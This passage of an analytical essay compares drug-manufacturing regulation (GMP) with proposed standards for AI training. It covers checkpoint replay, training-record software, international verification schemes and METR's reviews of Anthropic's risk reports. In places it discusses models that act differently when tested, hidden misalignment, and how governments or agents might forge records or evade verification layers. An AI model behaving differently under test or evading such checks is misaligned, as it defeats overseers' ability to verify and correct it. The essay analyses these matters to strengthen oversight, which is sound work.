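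No published work appears to propose GMP itself as the model for AI training, though a few come close. An early paper on frontier AI by Anderljung and others lists drug manufacturing among the industries that need a government licence, in a passage quoted in AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA*. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, an essay by a physician who has worked on clinical trials, includes a table comparing GMP and related guidelines with two general AI risk frameworks, but it takes most of its lessons from clinical trials. *VITAL* (2026) proposes a way to validate AI agents, but only those that drug companies use in drug development and clinical trials.

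Opponents' worry about delay applies more strongly to approval than to GMP. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control*, warns that a cautious agency could withhold AI services capable of saving patients' lives, but manufacturing rules do not by themselves keep a product off the market. However, under GMP without approval, an AI company could set itself a low standard and consistently meet it. A drug factory, by contrast, must follow the process in a dossier that a regulator has already accepted.

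Analogies like these can refute a claim that something is impossible. Biological drugs, for instance, disprove the claim that no regulator can validate a process whose product varies. An analogy can also supply a list of conditions to check, as Carpenter and Ezell's does. It cannot show that a method will work in a new setting, because the two cases may differ in ways nobody has noticed, and it cannot show how much a known difference matters. Salvador, for example, cites the FAA's safety record, which when he wrote was two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. That record reflects decades of crash investigations as well as the certification process, and AI regulators who copied the process would start without that experience.

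### Matching the concepts one by one

| Drug concept | Nearest AI counterpart | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Critical quality attribute | The result of a named test, such as the share of harmful requests a model fulfils | An agreed measure of whether a model has the goals its developer intended |
| Critical process parameter | The mixture of data, the rewards, the order of training steps | Public experiments on the largest models showing which settings affect safety |
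| Design space | None | A range of settings shown to produce acceptably safe models |
| Control strategy | Tests during training, filters around the model, monitoring after release | A regulator's agreement that the checks are sufficient |
| Change control | Retesting after fine-tuning | Agreed categories of change |

The gap is widest for the design space. Developers have "scaling laws", formulas that use the amount of training data and computing power to forecast how well a model will predict text. Salvador proposes that companies use them to forecast test scores. But scaling laws relate the settings of a process to ability, while a design space relates them to acceptable quality. A developer could accurately forecast a model's mathematics score without knowing whether the same settings would make it more or less honest.

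Building a design space would take many training runs. Testing ten settings at two levels each gives 2^10, or 1,024, combinations. A standard experimental design needs only 32 of them to estimate the effect of each setting, though it cannot separate all the interactions between settings. With five random seeds for each combination, that is 160 runs. A company could do this with small models and hope that the results held for large ones. Drug companies also work out most of their design spaces on small equipment, but they then check the results by making several full-size batches. A developer of frontier models can hardly afford to do the same with full-size training runs.

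Some AI companies already have a rough form of control strategy. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025, 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage risks as their models become more capable. A drug company proposes its control strategy to a regulator, who can reject it, while most AI companies answer only to themselves for their frameworks.

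Salvador suggests that a company tell the regulator before it fine-tunes a released model to fix a safety problem, then repeat a sample of the tests while the model stays on sale. ICH's Q12 guideline is much more detailed, with different reporting duties for changing a blender's speed and changing its type. Nobody has sorted changes to AI training by risk in this way. Doing so by intuition would be hard, because fine-tuning on harmless questions and answers can make a model less safe.

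### Repeated runs differ

A critic might object that GMP requires manufacturers to make the same product every time, which AI developers cannot do because two training runs with different seeds produce models that fail on different prompts. But biological drugs also vary between batches, and regulators accept them if the variation stays within limits. The draft Annex 22 is stricter about AI used in drug factories.

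Salvador's scheme includes a way to supervise a variable process without repeating it. The company forecasts the model's test scores at several points during training and gives a tolerance range for each. Suppose it forecasts a score of 60% to 70% on a biology test halfway through, and the model scores 78%. The company must then revise its later forecasts. If the revised forecasts are much higher, it must strengthen its security and safety measures, and in an extreme case the regulator can stop the run. A company could avoid missing its forecasts by declaring very wide ranges, but it would then have to pay for safeguards suited to the top of the range.

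This would catch surprises in what a model can do. Safety is harder to supervise this way because no published study has measured how much it normally varies between runs of a frontier model. The objection therefore fails in principle, but a regulator could not set a sensible tolerance until developers had measured this variation.

### There is no laboratory test for alignment

If a chemist uses an assay, a laboratory test that measures how much of a substance a sample contains, and reports 0.34% of an impurity, another laboratory can check the figure. No test produces a comparable figure for alignment, or how closely a model's goals match those its developers intended. Even the risk of an accident is hard to quantify. Salvador contrasts AI with commercial space launches, for which the FAA limits the expected number of casualties to 0.0001.

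One reply is that regulation can come before scientific understanding. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that regulation itself created much of the knowledge about how drugs work, because companies had to produce evidence before they could enter the market. Carpenter and Ezell add that drug regulators often accept a substitute for the outcome they care about. For example, they may approve a cancer drug because it slows tumour growth, without waiting years to learn whether patients live longer. AI regulators could likewise begin with imperfect measures and improve them.

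The reply is convincing for properties that measurement does not change. Measuring a tumour does not alter it, but some models can detect when they are being tested. Salvador gives Volkswagen as a cautionary example. The company fitted 11 million diesel vehicles with software that reduced emissions in laboratory tests but not in ordinary driving, and an employee eventually told regulators the truth. A model might learn to behave differently in tests without anyone at the company intending it, and then no employee would have anything to reveal.

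When a final test is unreliable, drug makers validate the process instead. To validate a steriliser, they put in spores that are unusually resistant to heat and check that the cycle kills them. An AI developer could similarly plant a known fault in an experimental model and check whether safety training removes it. Killing the spores is good evidence that the steriliser works because they are harder to kill than ordinary contamination. Nobody knows whether a planted fault is harder to remove than one that arises by itself, so removing it would be weaker evidence that safety training works.

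### One model, copied exactly

American aviation law separates approving a design from permitting a company to manufacture copies of it, as Mark and Scher explain. Copying an aircraft or a tablet can go wrong in many ways, and much of GMP exists to prevent that. But every copy of an AI model is exact, so a regulator might do better to study the model itself than to worry about whether the company could train another like it.

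This is right about copies, but developers often make new originals. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an opinion article, says that models often last only 10 to 15 months, and companies release updates in between. Suppose a company releases 12 versions in a year, and one training run in 20 produces a dangerous fault that the company's tests miss. The chance that at least one of the 12 has the fault is 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46%. The consistency of the training procedure then matters a great deal to users, even though each version is a single batch.

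Evidence about the process can also help a regulator judge a single batch. Doctors trust a CAR-T treatment, for example, partly because its maker has shown that the process works with other patients' cells. The same reasoning applies to a model whose failures are too rare for testing to find.

The objection should still change the priorities of an AI standard. A drug laboratory has only a few reserve tablets and destroys them as it tests them, whereas a developer can keep the exact model indefinitely. Inspectors can keep testing that model after release, including with methods invented after it was trained. A training standard could therefore demand less proof of repeatability than GMP does and much more examination of the released model.

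### Inputs that no test covers

A drug company tests its product for a stated disease at a stated dose. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems that cannot be tested this way. The user of an AI agent sets a goal, and the agent chooses the means, which may include software tools and other AI systems. The agent's behaviour can also drift as it works. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use them, while the customers who know the intended use may not know the weaknesses.

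*Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* points out a further problem, which is that drug testing was never meant to deal with people who deliberately use the product to harm others. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is roughly 3/*n*. The essay therefore estimates that about 3,000 teams, each with a budget of $1 million, would have to try and fail to extract a dangerous capability to show that fewer than one in 1,000 such teams could succeed. That would cost $3 billion, about 100 times as much as the clinical trial the essay uses for comparison, and the result would hold only for the methods those teams knew. Whoever adulterated heparin apparently chose a substance that would pass the official test, and someone attacking a model can adapt similarly.

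The best reply is that drug factories don't have to prevent misuse by themselves, because doctors decide who receives a drug, pharmacists dispense it, and regulators collect reports of harm. Carpenter and Ezell note that these professions and liability law developed alongside drug regulation, and that their AI equivalents are at an early stage. The regulator Salvador proposes would list each model's permitted uses and treat all others as illegal. The physician's essay recommends narrowing a model's uses until testing can cover them, which would remove much of a general-purpose model's value.

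A training standard cannot guarantee that a model will be safe in use, but it could require developers to state which uses and attacks their safety evidence covers. A hospital that wanted to use the model for something else would then know it had to do its own testing.

### Methods change faster than standards

ICH took 19 months to finalize its draft guideline on stability testing, longer than many AI models stay current. Mark and Scher consider slow rulemaking one of the largest obstacles to approval regulation in the United States.

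GMP largely avoids this problem by leaving the method in the company's own files. In aviation, the FAA instead keeps a general code and adds "special conditions" for aircraft with unusual features. The Airbus A380 had 32 of them. AI regulators could similarly add conditions for a new training method without reopening an international agreement.

Both solutions fail if the general text contains something that ages quickly. Salvador's threshold of 10^26 operations was above every existing model when he proposed it, but he expected it to become outdated because better algorithms let developers achieve the same capability with less computing power. *You can’t recall AI like a defective drug* argues that the average cost of bringing a drug to market, $1.1 billion, keeps the number of drug companies manageable, while AI has no comparable barrier to entry. Named tests also age, because developers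 typically reach the top of a benchmark within a few years, after which it no longer distinguishes one model from another.

Broad terms such as "validated" and "justified" stay useful much longer than specific technical requirements, but drug inspectors learn to interpret them by visiting many factories. Only a few companies train frontier models, and they keep their methods secret from one another. An AI inspector would have far fewer examples to learn from, and the best ones might come from the company under inspection.

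### Who gains from accepting inspection

A drug exporter accepts foreign inspectors because passing inspection can let it sell in their country. Carpenter and Ezell add that drug companies earn more from new products than from old ones, so even a profitable company wants the regulator to think well of it when it next applies for approval. Salvador expects AI companies to feel the same pressure, since newer models overtake old ones so quickly. But this incentive comes from the regulator's power to block a product. The AI Now Institute observes that without that power, large technology companies often treat fines as an ordinary expense.

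Manufacturing rules alone need not be prohibitively expensive. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* estimates that GMP's quality and testing requirements account for about $44 million of $1 billion spent on developing a drug. Clinical trials cost several times as much. These figures are rough and based partly on experts' experience, and an AI company's costs might be quite different.

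Customers could provide some of the missing incentive. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that insurance, audits and purchasing rules can reward careful developers. They use this formula for what an uncertain investment is worth to a buyer:

Risk-adjusted value = expected return − λ × standard deviation of the return

Here λ measures how much the buyer dislikes uncertainty. Suppose a bank expects an AI system to earn it $10 million, with a standard deviation of $4 million, and its λ is 0.5. The system is worth $8 million to the bank. If certified training halved the standard deviation, the value would rise to $9 million, and the bank should be willing to pay up to $1 million more for the certified system. But the formula includes only the bank's gains and losses. If the same model helped a stranger make a weapon, the victims would suffer most of the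 harm, so buyers will pay too little to prevent the worst harms. Tomei and colleagues do not claim that markets alone can protect society.

Governments have more reason to fear foreign inspectors in AI data centres than in drug factories. Someone who steals a drug recipe still has to build a factory and persuade a regulator to allow sales, whereas a stolen model's weights are the finished product, which the thief gets without spending the hundred million dollars or more that training cost. Mark and Scher note that governments may regard AI as a strategic technology and not want its secrets to reach rivals. Salvador's five deep obstacles include the danger that the United States would lose its lead in AI because of regulation.

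China has applied to let PIC/S examine its drug inspectorate, but it exports drugs and stands to gain from being trusted. It would get no comparable benefit from admitting foreign inspectors to its AI companies unless other countries made inspection a condition of sale.

Competition between countries does not necessarily weaken standards. Carpenter and Ezell note that European drug approval was once laxer than American approval and became stricter, whereas a race to the bottom would have loosened American approval. They are more concerned about AI because a country can refuse to import a bad drug, but harm from a badly trained model can spread across borders, and countries with weak rules might attract developers. They therefore think common minimum rules would matter far more for AI than for medicines. They also worry that very uniform rules would stop countries from learning from one another's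 experiments.

### Three clauses, as an illustration

The three clauses below are invented examples of what a training standard in the style of GMP might look like. No government or standards body has proposed them.

> Clause 1. Before training begins, the developer shall record each property the finished model must have, the test for it, the acceptable limit, and the reasons for that limit. If the developer later changes a limit, it shall record when and why.

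An inspector could check whether the company wrote the list before training, ran the tests and met the limits. If a company declared that its model would fulfil at most 2% of a set of dangerous requests, and the model fulfilled 3%, the company could not quietly raise the limit to 4%. Whether 2% was strict enough and which properties belong on the list are matters of judgement. Salvador wants such lists to be specific and comprehensive. Although it is easy to see whether a requirement is specific, nobody can prove that a list of dangers is complete, and he warns that a very detailed list can create an illusion of safety.

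> Clause 2. The developer shall identify the training settings that affect these properties and define the combinations of settings it may use. It shall support these combinations with experiments and keep the results of every run, including failures. It shall state the size of the models tested, the share of runs it expects to meet the limits and its confidence in that estimate.

The last sentence includes a probability, which ICH's definition of a design space lacks, so an inspector has something to calculate. If a company claims 95% confidence that at least 95% of runs will meet the limits, and its only evidence is a series of passes, the file must contain at least 59 of them. The inspector could also compare the settings of the actual run with the permitted combinations, though she might need to replay part of the training to confirm that the log was genuine. She would have to judge whether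 experiments on small models apply to a much larger one, and experts might reasonably disagree.

> Clause 3. Before changing the data, rewards, software or order of training, the developer shall assess how the change could affect the declared properties. The developer shall obtain the regulator's approval if the change could cause harm that the developer's tests might miss. It shall notify the regulator of any other change likely to affect a declared property, and record all remaining changes.

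Here an inspector could compare two versions of the code and data, look for unassessed differences, and check that the company had sent the necessary notices. Deciding which changes could cause harm that the tests might miss takes imagination as well as knowledge. The company that contaminated valsartan overlooked such a danger when it changed its process, and it would probably have put the change in the wrong category. Nobody would have assessed Google's misapplied penalty, because nobody had decided to make that change. To catch it, someone would have had to compare the approved settings with those the run used.

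## Checking that a training procedure was followed: proposals and prototypes

To check whether a training run used the approved settings, an outsider needs records they can trust. Drug inspectors never rely on only one kind of record, and each of their usual sources has a rough counterpart in AI.

| In a drug factory | In AI training | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Master record and batch record | The training program and settings, with a log of the data, seed and results of one run | Whether the run matched the plan |
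| Audit trail of changes to computer records | A log in which each entry depends on the one before | Whether anyone altered an entry later |
| Reserve samples | Saved copies of the model, including half-trained ones | Whether repeating a stage gives the same result |
| Interviews with staff | Interviews, and private channels for whistleblowers | Whether people's accounts match the records |
| Watching the work | Visits to data centres, cameras, and devices that measure what the chips are doing | Whether the chips did the declared work and nothing else |

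Saved copies of a half-trained model could be more useful than reserve tablets. A laboratory can test a reserve tablet but can't use it to remake the batch. An inspector who has a saved copy, the data and the program can rerun the next stage of training and check whether her result matches the company's.

Checking that an AI training procedure was followed is not yet routine. The evidence consists of feasibility studies, a prototype that its designers tested on small models, and a few outside reviews of AI companies' safety claims.

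### Repeating part of a run

A training run adjusts a model's weights in a long series of updates, each based on one batch of examples. Every so often the software saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model and everything else needed to resume training. Developers keep checkpoints in case a machine fails, but an inspector can also use them as evidence.

The developer first commits to its data, code and checkpoints by giving the inspector a hash of each file, which is a short string computed from its contents. The developer can keep the files secret but can't replace them later, because nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash. The inspector then picks some segments of the training run at random, such as the one between checkpoints 400 and 401. A computer that both sides trust loads checkpoint 400 with the data and code for that segment, confirms that they match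 the hashes, repeats the updates and compares the result with checkpoint 401. Each segment starts where the previous one ended, so the checkpoints form a chain from the initial weights to the finished model.

The arithmetic is the same as for a sterility test. If a developer has misreported 10 segments, an inspector who repeats 1% of all segments has about a 10% chance of repeating at least one of the false ones. The chance is 63% for 100 false segments and 95% for 300. A brief deviation would probably go undetected. But unlike a sterility test, checking a segment doesn't use it up, so an inspector who becomes suspicious can go back and repeat more.

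Repeating 1% of a training run that cost $100 million would cost about $1 million. Storing checkpoints adds to that cost. At 12 bytes per parameter, a checkpoint for a trillion-parameter model takes 12 terabytes, so a thousand of them would take 12 petabytes.

The trusted computer may be harder to arrange than the money. It must not leak the developer's secrets, and the inspector must be sure its reports are accurate. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this kind of shared infrastructure "a tall order" for rival governments.

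Even an honest developer's segment may not match exactly, because of the rounding differences that gave Chang and colleagues different models from a single seed. For example, if a machine kept only three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice would give 100, because each sum would round down. Adding the two 0.4s first and then the 100 would give 101. Real chips keep more digits, so each rounding error is smaller, but they do vastly more additions.

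An inspector can limit rounding differences by using the same kind of chip and starting from a checkpoint, so that they build up over only one short segment. She still needs a tolerance for the differences that remain. If accurately reported segments exceed it once in 1,000 times, repeating 1,000 of them gives a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. A wider tolerance would cause fewer false alarms but let larger real differences pass. A standard would therefore need a procedure for investigating mismatches, as GMP has for unexplained discrepancies in a batch record.

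### A prototype that records every update

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that avoids most of the storage and repeats updates on the developer's own machines during training. Liu and Sharma built it so that researchers could trust one another's published results without paying to reproduce them, and they have opened a public leaderboard for certified runs.

For every update, the software records a fingerprint of the weights before and after, along with hashes of the data batch and the optimiser's state (the running figures that help determine how far each weight moves). It makes the fingerprint by combining the weights according to fixed random patterns, which is quick enough to do at every update and lets an inspector check later whether a finished model matches the record. Each entry also contains a hash of the previous entry and a signature from a single-use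 key, so anyone who altered an old entry would break the chain.

The software records each update before deciding, by a random draw, whether to repeat it. The developer therefore can't follow the procedure only for the updates that will be checked. In the tests, the software repeated about 1% of updates. Each time, it restored the earlier state, ran the program that the developer had committed to at the start, and compared the results. The inspector receives a record of these steps but not the program. She checks that the chain is intact, that the software made the draws properly, that the repeated updates matched, and that the released weights appear in the record.

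The data hashes also let someone who holds a particular text check whether the model trained on it. The draft Annex 22 requires companies to keep test data out of training, and an inspector could use the hashes to check that an AI developer had done so. This check detects only identical wording, so a negative result would not rule out training on similar material.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. They substituted, added and removed training text and measured how often the system detected the changes. It almost always detected changes large enough, judging by earlier research, to implant harmful behaviour. An older statistical method was reasonably fast but could not reliably detect added text. Liu and Sharma also altered a finished model in ways meant to preserve its fingerprint, and the check detected every alteration they report.

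The software added modest overhead. Training the largest model took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory. But that model ran on two graphics chips, whereas frontier developers use tens or hundreds of thousands. Liu and Sharma measured the overhead over 100 million tokens of training. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 1.2 × 10^18 operations, roughly one 80-millionth of the 10^26 at which Salvador would start regulating. The software did some of its work while the chips were waiting for one another. Chips also wait in larger runs, so the overhead might stay low, but the experiments can't confirm it.

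The system's security depends on a small, deliberately obscured program that runs on the developer's machine. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot forge or modify this program. They don't claim that it is completely secure, and they have not carried out a full professional audit. In a limited test, they had an AI agent try for eight hours to produce a false record that would pass, and it failed. This is mild evidence that the system could stop a dishonest graduate student, but little evidence that it could stop a government with specialists and years to spend. Liu and Sharma also prove a mathematical limit on undetected cheating, but in the worst case it is much weaker than the detection rates they measured, so the claim of near-certain detection rests mainly on the experiments.

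An inspector using the system to check compliance with a training standard would need the initial and final weights. Most frontier developers keep these secret, so she would have to examine them under secure conditions. The training program also stays hidden from her, so she would learn that the company ran the same program throughout, but not what the program does. Someone would have to read the program to find out whether it includes the safety training described in the company's file.

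The experiments also covered only pre-training. In reinforcement learning, a record of the updates alone would presumably include the model's scored answers as data without showing where the scores came from. A useful standard for safety training would therefore also have to cover the grader that produced the scores.

### Verification between rival governments

A treaty would need checks that work against a government determined to hide a violation. Scher and Thiergart consider how to locate AI chips, confirm that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and confirm that a reported evaluation used the real model. They conclude that countries could probably verify many agreements, even at short notice, if the political will were strong. But the vast majority of the methods they reviewed need years of research before they are ready.

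Scher and Thiergart's optimism depends on access, which can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras as soon as governments let them into the data centres. It is much harder to tell from a chip's power use whether it is training a model. Scher and Thiergart think this might be feasible, especially if inspectors could temporarily see the code to learn which power readings go with which tasks. Early inspections would therefore probably intrude on companies' secrets more than later ones. A less intrusive option is to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data, so that they can answer users' questions but can't efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access for this, but wouldn't need to read code.

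Inspectors could also account for computing power as a drug factory accounts for powder. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can verify that declared work used 6.9 million of them, the remaining 300,000 are too few for a prohibited run that would need 2 million. This method works best for very large computations. Safety training usually takes much less computing power than pre-training, so the method would be less useful for checking whether a company had done all of it as declared.

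Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) designed a more complete system in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, based on a literature review, 18 expert interviews and their own analysis. The system covers projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. Inspectors would have to establish that the declared models were developed as claimed and have the required properties, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent "layers" of evidence for establishing this.

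| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers that one side may not trust |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides compare the traffic between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters help estimate the total work, and trusted computers repeat samples of it | Unsolved technical problems, and the need for separate trusted computers |
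| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations privately | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Depends on how well people can lie |
| National intelligence | Governments gather their own evidence | Adversarial, and hard for third parties to check |

Baker and colleagues believe that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance alone, and they found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified. Interviews and whistleblower programmes could begin with relatively little preparation. Governments could probably get around the chips and devices until researchers make substantial progress. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification could expose secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power, which is one reason they limit it to large projects.

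The value of having six layers depends heavily on how independent they are. If each had a 50% chance of exposing a violation and they were independent, at least one would expose it 98% of the time. But whistleblowing, interviews and much intelligence work all rely on someone who knows about the violation to reveal it. A small, loyal group could defeat all three at once, and nobody has finished building the other three.

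In *Part III* of their series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) develop the idea of building verification into the hardware. Each AI chip would have a second processor, in a tamper-resistant enclosure, to produce evidence of what the chip had done and restrict what it could do next. Rival countries would have to trust the design. They could develop it together and justify every choice to one another, or each side could supply its own processor, and the device would lock itself if the two processors gave different results.

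They would also have to trust the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest that an international body take perhaps one finished device in 1,000 for detailed examination. It would have a 63% chance of catching at least one compromised device if there were 1,000 of them, but under 10% if there were 100. Drug laboratories face the same problem of small samples, and the proposed remedy is also familiar: test every processor automatically, control who enters the factory, and keep cameras and resident inspectors there to watch production.

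Even a perfect training record would not cover a different model that the company later substituted for the recorded one. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling models in use. Major companies already use the technology behind 15 of them. Ansari judged none of the 20 adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself.

### Following a procedure that doesn't work

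A certificate from Liu and Sharma's software can show that a company followed its training procedure, but not that the procedure was sound. If Google had used the software to record the run with its misapplied penalty, the run would still have earned a valid certificate, because the penalty would have been part of the program and every update would have matched when repeated.

Baker and colleagues make the same distinction. An inspector might prove that a company used less computing power than the rule permits, or that its model scored below a limit on a test of dangerous capabilities, but somebody still has to show that the rule reduces risk. Scher and Thiergart add that the science of evaluating models is at an early stage, so many important properties may remain impossible to verify even if engineers solve all the security problems.

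Trustworthy records would still help researchers find out which procedures work. If a developer cites a series of clean runs as evidence that its procedure is reliable, verified training records could show that those runs took place, and a full account of the company's chip-hours could make it hard to leave out large runs that failed. Regulators would want that assurance because companies can invent results, as Ranbaxy did with its stability data. But authentic results could still mislead if the test for a "clean" run measures the wrong thing.

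### Outside reviews of a company's safety case

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has gone further than checking records by reviewing whether companies' evidence supports their conclusions about safety. Much of this work concerns Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it has missed. The report uses four kinds of evidence that a drug regulator would recognise. The first is experience with earlier models, which resembles a record of past batches. The second is experience with training processes that were adversarial by design, which resembles putting resistant spores in a steriliser. The other two are the particular training processes Anthropic used and its tests of the finished models. Anthropic rates hidden misalignment as "unlikely"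 based on either the earlier models or the final tests, but only "somewhat unlikely" based on the training processes, whereas drug regulators normally put more trust in the process.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July 2026. They thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the training procedure worked, and there will be less reason for reassurance as models become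 more capable.

The reviewers read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public one. Because of those examples, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An equally careful reader who saw only the public version would have judged the monitoring too favourably.

This was a relatively light review, based solely on the internal report, so it was more like reading a dossier than inspecting a factory. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, whereas a drug inspector doesn't need the manufacturer's permission to report her findings. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions during its review of their text.

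Outside review can also press a company to improve its argument. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI automating research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version, and published its original review alongside an updated one that accounted for the expected changes.

METR's access has since grown. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it, including information about training, would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. It would instead let evaluators see the evidence and publish their reasoning. It also said evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

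The first results appeared on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what it had to leave out.

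Redactions had mattered much less in the spring, when METR examined the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that, apart from stated exceptions, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions from publication. The two projects addressed different questions, so the contrast doesn't show that Anthropic became more secretive. Deeper access probably gives evaluators more material that a company won't let anyone publish, and readers then have to take more of the evaluator's judgement on trust. The public can't read a drug company's dossier either, but foreign authorities can join an inspection and see how well the inspectors work.
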